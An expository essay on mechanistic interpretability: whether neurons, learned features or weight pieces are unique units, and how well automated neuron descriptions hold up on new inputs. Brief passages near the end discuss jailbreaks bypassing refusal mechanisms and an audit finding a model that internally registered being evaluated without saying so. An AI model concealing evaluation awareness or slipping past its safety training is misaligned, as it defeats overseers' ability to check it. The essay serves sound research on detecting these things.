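The likely explanation is that even a random network processes the same word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for the word "dog", and "fires on the word dog" describes that feature very well. Heap and colleagues checked how many tokens each feature responded to. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random networks, features responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

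Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar after shuffling their model's weights. The autoencoder found many features for single tokens, and others they couldn't interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text. So training seems to produce the more abstract features. But a dictionary's high average score is weak evidence that it contains such features, unless random networks score lower on the same test.

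### Neuron circuits are not unique either

Going back to neurons would give us fixed units, but those units can still allow more than one explanation of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check huge numbers of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

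They ran every possible part of this network by itself and found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. One reading might be "A or B, but not both" and another "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer but reach it by different steps. On average, each circuit had 536 readings that fit its activations, making more than 45,000 explanations in total.

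Starting from the algorithm didn't help. Méloux and colleagues searched for groups of neurons that behave like the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms when someone changes the neurons' values. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that began with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

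The problem may be less serious in practice than it looks on this task. The task has only four combinations of inputs, so many explanations will fit by accident, and a richer task would rule some of them out. The test for circuits was also lenient, because it required faithfulness but not completeness. Méloux and colleagues favour stricter criteria of this kind, but doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough.

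### Does a unit have to be unique?

Leask and colleagues think that learned features can be useful without being canonical, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. Their view is convincing when a researcher needs only one feature that works. Someone who wants to know when a model is reading DNA sequences can use the DNA feature, even though another training run might have produced a slightly different one.

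Learned features are less convincing as evidence when the researcher wants to show that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose point out that some people hoped to list all of a model's features and so establish, for example, that it will never lie. Finding no feature for lying in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none, since a larger dictionary or a different random seed might have produced one. The feature could also be in the reconstruction error.

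Another reply is that several decompositions can be correct at once and differ only in how detailed they are. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one feature fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three base64 features: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

That reply doesn't work as well for rival circuits, which describe different steps in a network's computation. Méloux and colleagues mention two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a network predict the same results for every possible intervention, we may have to accept both. But researchers can change any neuron or weight, so they should first look for an intervention where the accounts predict different results.

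Researchers can also train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more autoencoders had better descriptions on average. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent finding that individual features may vary between separately trained autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy recur. (A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions.) This would make a group of features a more reliable unit than any single feature in it.

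Keeping only stable features would throw away some readable ones, such as the feature for Supreme Court citations. Selecting for stability also can't detect a bias that every run shares. If the penalty favours one feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", it may do so whatever the random seed. To catch that kind of error, researchers need to compare the learned features with known units or find evidence that later parts of the network use them.

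Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis about a particular behaviour. By that standard, learned features are justified where no neuron has a clear role, as with DNA in the small language model. The case for them is much weaker where a few hundred neurons already account for a behaviour, as with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Units that are not single directions

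Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and principal components all describe activations as sums of directions, but some of what a network represents may not fit that form. Leask and colleagues mention a group of learned features in GPT-2 whose combined activity forms a circle for the days of the week. No single direction can represent a cycle in which Sunday is next to Monday, so the natural unit is the whole circle. Similarly, Fel and colleagues propose that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous manifold.

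A plain sum also ignores order. If a network represented a sentence by adding a direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks instead multiply a vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its position in the structure (the role), and add the products.

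For example, let cats be (2, 1) and dogs be (0, 3), and let the roles of subject and object be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying a word by its role gives a small grid of numbers, with the word in the first column if it is the subject and in the second if it is the object. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the sums are:

| Sentence | First column | Second column | Plain sum of the words |
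|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Dogs chase cats | (0, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |

Real networks would stretch and rotate this grid, so the columns wouldn't be visible in the activations. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted an equation of this form to the activations of several networks, including seven large language models, and replaced the activations with the equation's output. The networks' behaviour changed little. The researchers could also edit the structure. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

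A dictionary could imitate this with separate features for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, but it would need one for every pair of word and role. With 1,000 words and ten roles, that makes 10,000 features instead of 1,010 vectors. McCoy and colleagues also fitted their equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. We wouldn't expect that if the network had a separate feature for each pair. But researchers have to propose the roles before they fit the equation, so it is better for confirming a guess about a network's structure than for finding a structure nobody has thought of.

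## Can single weights or pieces of weight matrices be units?

Neurons and learned features both describe activations. Training adjusts the weights, not the activations, and the weights are the same for every input. If we knew what a piece of the weights does, we might be better able to predict the network's behaviour on untried inputs, and to change it by editing that piece. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that a transcoder is a different function from the MLP block it replaces, so explaining the transcoder may not explain the network.

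A weight matrix has no obvious parts except its individual numbers. Some researchers therefore split the matrices of ordinary networks into simpler ones. Others train networks with so few nonzero weights that people can read each weight individually.

### Splitting a matrix

Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Given an input x, a piece computes the number v · x and outputs u multiplied by that number. It reads from direction v and writes to direction u. This makes each piece a rank-one matrix. The incoming weights of a single neuron also form a rank-one matrix, as does a single weight surrounded by zeros, so the method allows neurons and single weights as units, among many other possibilities.

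Let W be the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). We can split it exactly into A + B or into C + D:

- A = (2, 2)(1, 1)ᵀ, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)
- B = (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)
- C = (3, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ, with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0)
- D = (1, 3)(0, 1)ᵀ, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3)

| Input | Output of W | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 0 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
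| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | 0 | (2, −2) | (3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0 | (1, 3) |

If the layer only receives inputs like the first two, A and B are the better pieces because each input needs just one of them, and if it only receives inputs like the last two, C and D are better. W alone doesn't determine which split is better, so researchers have to run the network on data and look for the split that needs the fewest pieces per input. A decomposition of the weights therefore still depends on which data they use.

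### From toy networks to a language model

Dan Braun and colleagues published the first version of the method in early 2025. Each piece was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of computation. Users also had to guess how many pieces each input would use, and the method found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to rank-one pieces and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

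They also changed how the method decides which pieces an input needs. A second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, and training adjusts everything so that the output stays the same. A penalty keeps the values of g low. If a piece has g = 0, removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged, however much of the other unneeded pieces is also removed.

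Scaling down each piece by a random amount helps detect pieces that cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unneeded in a cruder test. But if the method keeps 90 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second, the score rises by 3.5.

The 2026 version, called VPD, also searches for the *most* damaging combination of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The result had about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed 205 on average at each token position. They then measured how well the pieces reproduce the model:

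| What the model runs on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Its original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. By that measure, a model running only on its needed pieces has lost most of what it learned in training. The results are even worse in the worst-case test, where the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a long enough search can exploit meaningless noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

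Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. In one attention layer, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be". Most pieces in that layer are spread over several heads. One pair makes the model attend to the last few tokens, and removing the pair's contribution ends this behaviour in every head that showed it. Researchers usually attribute the behaviour to a single "previous token head", so for this layer the head looks like the wrong unit.

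Bushnaq and colleagues also hand-edited a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons. They changed its writing direction so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method, given 947 examples, got the same result with fewer side effects. They had also picked a task where the relevant pieces were unusually easy to find.

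### Six pieces or 150?

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.59. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest pieces that would keep this prediction and found that six were enough. With everything else switched off, the probability of "her" rose to 0.90. Four of the six carry the information that the princess is female from one word to the next, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

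The six-piece explanation leaves out most of the computation. When the researchers searched for the worst combination of the other pieces to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. With a more robust set of 150 pieces, it still fell to 0.44. The six pieces can produce "her" by themselves, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. One of the six also seems to be polysemantic, since it responds to both women's names and some scientific text.

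Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, because researchers usually switch off everything outside a circuit at once. The circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement passed that kind of test, but it might need to be larger to pass a worst-case test.

### Are the pieces more unique than learned features?

Dictionaries of learned features change with their size and random seed. Parameter decomposition depends less on size. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every feature they had. This is because an unneeded piece may be switched back on at any time, so if VPD split one mechanism into several near-copies for different contexts, switching on the spare copies would make the output too large.

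VPD does worse at finding the same pieces when the random seed changes. For each piece from one run, the researchers found the most similar piece from another run, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders scored 0.81 when trained in the usual way but only 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, so the training objective may explain much of the difference.

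On this evidence, parameter components are no more uniquely determined than learned features, though they avoid one cause of the ambiguity. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful to the network.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) try to narrow the choice by tying each piece of a weight matrix to a learned feature, so that the piece is active exactly when the feature is. They compared their method with VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. A language model saw four passages on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. For the matrix from Qwen-3-8B, the language model was right 57 per cent of the time with their pieces and 22 per cent with VPD's.

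This suggests that VPD's success on a small model may not carry over to large ones. However, Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and VPD has five training objectives to balance, so someone with more practice might get better results. Cao and colleagues' solution probably doesn't make the pieces unique either, because the learned features it relies on may vary between training runs.

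### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided decomposition by training models whose weights are easier to read. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

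They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level, fixing the removed parts at their average values. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with just nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP block writes two numbers to the residual stream at the opening mark. The first indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the sign of the second indicates whether it is double or single. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model outputs.

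Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, so they predicted that the full model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, which is good evidence for their account because they made the prediction before seeing the mistake.

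Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best ordinary ones.

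The small circuits may also be misleading. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori found similarly small circuits in sparse models trained on children's stories. He then applied the same pruning procedure to a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure produced a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95 per cent accurate, though the model had never learned the task.

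In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences where one name was male and the other female. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, presumably because they chose whichever pronoun didn't match the second name. The original model got 81 per cent of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

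Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He also mostly set removed parts to zero, and he thinks using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. But his results, like the princess example, suggest that a small circuit can get the right answer without being the one the model uses.

### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined nonzero weights without choosing a task first. They set one MLP weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. One rule, for example, is that a weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

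To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001. Recovery is then 0.9. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, if restoring the weight everywhere *else* repaired at most a quarter of the damage, and if it applied to no more than half of all positions. The researchers then tested the best rule for each weight on new text:

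| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, web text and books | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which doesn't match either column. The stricter column is more reliable, because a weight with a tiny effect can pass once by luck. The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, but the sparse models did better with all four that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried.

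They add that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if we count the zeros. That is true but not very informative, because a weight of zero does nothing. Even for a nonzero weight, a rule describes only when the weight matters, not what it computes. But the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the unexplained weights may have roles that the rules couldn't express.

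Reading the weights can correct a description of a neuron. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its incoming weights raise its activation on those verbs, but others lower it on "thought" and "believed". A list of the passages that activate the neuron would not show that these similar words suppress it.

### What about ordinary models?

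The sparse story model and its ordinary counterpart have the same architecture, so the gap between 9.6 and 1.5 per cent suggests that sparse training creates readable weights. One reason to expect this is that each weight coming into an MLP neuron connects it to one coordinate of the residual stream, and in an ordinary transformer those coordinates are largely arbitrary. Rotating the stream would change nearly all of these weights, but a rank-one piece would stay intact because its reading direction would rotate with the stream. In a sparse model, a rotation would replace the zeros with nonzero weights, so the coordinates are no longer arbitrary.

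Studying sparse models could still help us understand ordinary ones if both learn similar algorithms. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to check this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

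These edits show that the two models represent some of the same information and that a bridge can translate between their representations, but not that the ordinary model uses the same nine connections, or anything like them, to close a string. Because Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one, we also can't tell from the experiment whether the two would have learned the same algorithm independently.

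## Does a description of a unit hold on new inputs?

A description of a neuron is usually based on a sample of inputs, mostly the few that activated the neuron most strongly. Critics object that such a description may reflect the sample as much as the neuron.

### One unit, several datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a description of a unit that fits one dataset may not fit another. For individual units in the language model BERT, they collected the sentences that activated each unit most strongly in several datasets. A unit's top sentences within one dataset often seemed to share a simple theme, but its top sentences in another dataset shared a different one. People who looked for patterns found an average of about 2.5 per unit.

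Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations and the narrowness of common text collections. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble each other, but which sentences those are depends on the collection. If a unit's activation rises with both formal language and mentions of money, its top ten sentences might all be payment clauses in a set of contracts and letters from lawyers in a set of novels. Someone who saw only one set would give the unit a plausible but wrong description.

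The same illusion appeared for linear combinations of units, so we can't avoid it by studying directions instead of neurons. The illusion is also weaker evidence against neurons than it seems, because the units studied were coordinates of BERT's final output, not the hidden units of an MLP block. The advice to check a description on several datasets still applies to any unit. Méloux and colleagues would go further and treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against.

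### A chess neuron

A large and varied dataset doesn't solve the problem if researchers look only at the strongest activations. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of 100,000 passages, and the 20 that activate it most are all about chess. A researcher describes it as a chess neuron. In fact, only 100 of the 1,000 passages are about chess, and the neuron is silent on another 50 chess passages. Two standard measures reveal the errors:

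recall = firings that fit the description / all firings = 100 / 1,000 = 10%

precision = firings that fit the description / all inputs that fit it = 100 / 150 = 67%

The description's recall is 100 per cent on the top 20 passages, but over the whole dataset it misses nine in ten of the neuron's firings. Accuracy hides this because the description is correct on 99.05 per cent of all passages, when simply saying "this neuron never fires" would be correct on 99 per cent.

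### Letting a model write the descriptions

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and test descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of it. Then, in a step called simulation, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

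Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. (Cammarata gives 1.7 per cent for the same project, using the project's most generous measure.) A neuron with a low score may still have a clear role, since GPT-4 may have described or simulated it badly.

The high scores were also unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each score came from just ten passages, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. The chess description would do very well on such a test, because the five top passages are all about chess and, about 95 per cent of the time, none of the five random ones would reveal either kind of error.

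EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also gives the example of a unit that fires on the word "stop" only in some contexts. A simulator that marks "stop" in every context can still get a high correlation.

### False alarms, misses and effects

Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the 1,700 best descriptions. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, then ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL to see whether the neuron fired. To look for misses, they found text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the description. They also checked the resulting sentences by hand.

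Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. So the descriptions were informative but often wrong. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, higher scores from GPT-4 didn't go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

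The test for misses was strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing. GPT-4 had written its descriptions from strong activations, so some of the misses were probably weak firings that may not affect the model much. The false alarms still count against the descriptions, because a neuron that is silent on "Thursday" doesn't detect weekdays in general.

Some descriptions were also too vague to test properly. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to".

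Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect the model's output. They explain the method with neurons described as responding to years. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should predict 2024. Suppose we replace those neurons' activations with the ones they have on "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on those neurons to identify the year in the prompt, it should now predict 2001. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the right tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, the researchers chose the highest-scoring neurons among those with relevant descriptions.

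These neurons had no more effect than the same number of random ones, except for those described as responding to numbers. Neurons chosen by how well their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect, and in the first layer the top 20 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of it. So some neurons in these layers affected the tasks, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor way to find them.

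The test is strict, though. A neuron might correctly signal "this is a year" without carrying information about *which* year, and swapping its activation would then have no effect. Huang and colleagues also found no task where changing one neuron changed the answer, as we would expect if several neurons do the same job.

### Testing the scores

Improving descriptions won't help much if the score used to judge them doesn't separate good ones from bad ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 such scores in two simple ways. Both tests start with labels that mark which inputs contain a concept and that match a neuron well. The missing labels test removes about half of the labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are about twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A sound score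 should fall in both tests.

| Score | Neurons whose score fell with labels missing | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Overlap divided by combined area | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation on randomly chosen inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 passed, including ordinary correlation, F1 and the overlap score that Bau and colleagues used for image models in 2017. Showing people a neuron's top examples and asking whether a description fits them amounts to measuring recall on those examples, so it can't detect a description that is too broad. If a neuron fires only for pets, "animal" fits all of its top images as well as "pet" does.

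Bills and colleagues used the kind of sampling in the last row. Bricken and colleagues also used it to score learned features, so the weakness isn't specific to neurons. Most of the scores that fail do so because neurons are rarely active. When a neuron is active on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall can detect extra labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced a concept with a real broader category, which may be closer to the mistakes that real descriptions make than random changes to labels are. They also tested the scores on units whose function they knew, such as the final units of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. On a scale where 1 means that every correct description scores higher than every wrong one, ordinary correlation got 0.88 and the version with top and random inputs got 0.66.

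*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that treating a neuron as either on or off loses information, and instead describes its activation as a weighted sum of concepts. For example, the activation might be roughly 3 when a passage mentions cats, 1 when it mentions dogs and 4 when it mentions both.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write several descriptions for each neuron, one for each group of related triggers, and revise them based on how well they predict activations. In the layers they studied, the average number of descriptions per neuron ranged from about two to six. After revision, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.39 to 0.66, up to 0.1 higher than before. But Liu and colleagues drew the groups from text that strongly activates each neuron, so the scores don't measure how much of a neuron's activity falls outside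 all of its descriptions.

### Four tests in 2026

Tigges and colleagues set more varied tests in November 2026. Research agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of the neurons. A separate judge model then used the descriptions.

In a detection test, a judge uses the description to predict whether the neuron will fire somewhere in a passage. The judge was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a strong result if half the passages activate the neuron, since guessing would then be right 50 per cent of the time. But random text makes the test easy, because a judge needs only a rough description to tell a passage about Denver from one about tax law. Telling passages about Denver from passages about Salt Lake City would be a better test of whether the description is too broad.

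An accuracy of 95 per cent is also less useful when a neuron rarely fires, because most of the passages the judge flags can be wrong. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95 per cent of both the active and the silent passages, then in 100,000 passages the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

A vague description is less likely to pass the mode classification test, because the judge has to tell a neuron's different roles apart. "Places and weather" might be enough to predict that the Colorado neuron will fire, but not whether it is firing in its main mode or its rare tornado mode. The headline results cover only the other three tests.

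In simulation, the judge predicts the activation token by token, as in the 2023 project, but Tigges and colleagues score the predictions differently. They compare the damage from switching a neuron off with the damage that remains when the predicted activations replace the real ones. Errors therefore count in proportion to the damage they cause. Where activations are strong, the predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

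The 73 per cent is a share of the damage that was possible to repair, which may be less than all the damage. Suppose switching a neuron off raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of this. Recovering 73 per cent of 0.008 is about 0.0058, or 58 per cent of all the damage. It would also help to compare this with a cruder simulation that sets the neuron to one fixed value whenever its description applies. If that recovered 65 per cent of the repairable damage, most of the recovery would come from knowing when the neuron fires rather than how strongly.

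The fourth test, input synthesis, is to write new text that activates the neuron. Tigges and colleagues report that text written with the help of the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions do more than summarise that corpus. Similarly, in neuroscience, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but differences appeared when researchers used them to create images meant to control how cells fire.

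But a description can pass this test and still be far too narrow. The chess description might help someone write a passage that makes the neuron fire strongly, even if it misses 90 per cent of the neuron's firings. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based only on newly generated inputs are generally biased towards descriptions that are too narrow.

The tests are stronger together because they can reveal different errors. Tigges and colleagues also found that descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations, which the model depends on most. That is a good reason to accept a description that misses weak activations, as long as those activations stay unimportant on other kinds of text.

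### Inputs nobody sampled

People who want to know whether a model is safe often care most about inputs that are rare in ordinary text. If a trigger never appears in n independent samples, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it occurs less often than about 3/n. For a million passages, that is a rate of about three in a million. Someone trying to get around a model's safety training can search for the trigger and use it every time, so a low rate might be reassuring only if inputs arrived at random.

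testingthewaters lists inputs on which the Goodfire results need testing: jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training), gibberish, strange tokens that are known to make models misbehave, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests a good baseline, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. A neuron for violent language that fires on a violent prompt adds little. It would be more useful if it fired on a coded request that looks harmless.

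Some evidence comes from text closer to these cases. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and found that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions are useful beyond the random web text on which researchers often test them. However, harmful text in a benchmark differs from an attack designed to avoid detection.

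Another approach is to write a new description of a model's internal state for each input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to put a whole activation vector into words and another to rebuild the vector from those words. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. This approach avoids relying on one fixed description per neuron, but the model that writes the explanations could fail on unusual inputs, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

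People who defend studying individual neurons can also reply that they don't rely on descriptions alone. They switch neurons off, or move their outputs to other layers, to check that the neurons affect the network's answer.

An experiment on familiar inputs doesn't establish what would happen on unfamiliar ones. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, then those activations affect refusal under the conditions tested, but this doesn't show that they are *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which may bypass them.

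We can predict a little more from the weights, because they are the same on every input. When the "John" neuron fires on a jailbreak, it must add or subtract a multiple of the same vector it does on any other input. We can be sure of that without testing any jailbreaks, but we can't be sure what will make the neuron fire or what later layers will do with the vector in an unfamiliar context.

To predict how a network will behave on new inputs, researchers need to know the mechanism, including what drives each unit and what uses its output. Gao and colleagues understood the circuit that counts open brackets in their weight-sparse model well enough to predict a mistake on long lists before they had seen it. A list of the passages that most activate each neuron probably wouldn't have suggested that mistake. But their circuit was very small, and they had trained the model to make its weights easy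 to read.

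## Do the same units appear in other networks?

Researchers spent months on the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that few people use today. Their work is much more useful if other networks have curve detectors too. If every network had its own units, researchers would have to start over with each new model, and they might not finish before developers replaced it.

Olah and colleagues compared the possibility that units don't recur across networks to a world in which every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists in that world might give up on cells in general and study only a few important species. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to pick a few important models and hope that these "stop changing every year". If units do recur, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of units and use it to look up the ones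 they find in each new network.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that the same units appear in different networks. They had seen curve detectors and one other kind of low-level unit in image networks with several different designs, including some trained to recognise places instead of objects.

Universality has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, separately trained networks contain the same units, so a neuron in one network has a counterpart in another that does the same job. In the weak version, networks contain the same *kinds* of unit or use the same kind of algorithm, but individual units don't have to match.

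### Matching neurons

Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights have no reason to put the same unit in the same place, so neuron 12 in one may have nothing to do with neuron 12 in the other. To find counterparts, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and compare the activations. For neuron i in the first network and neuron j in the second, the correlation is

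ρ = average of (aᵢ − μᵢ)(aⱼ − μⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ)

where a is a neuron's activation on an input, μ is its average activation and σ is its standard deviation. Researchers calculate ρ for every pair and take the highest value for each neuron as its best match.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that two neurons do the same thing. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies. Suppose 10 per cent of the images contain fur and 9 per cent contain dogs, all of them furry. If one neuron is on for every image with fur and the other for every image with a dog, their correlation is 0.94, even though a fur coat would set off only the first. To tell them apart, researchers could test the neurons on fur coats and hairless dogs, or check whether the supposed dog detector draws on earlier detectors for snouts and ears.

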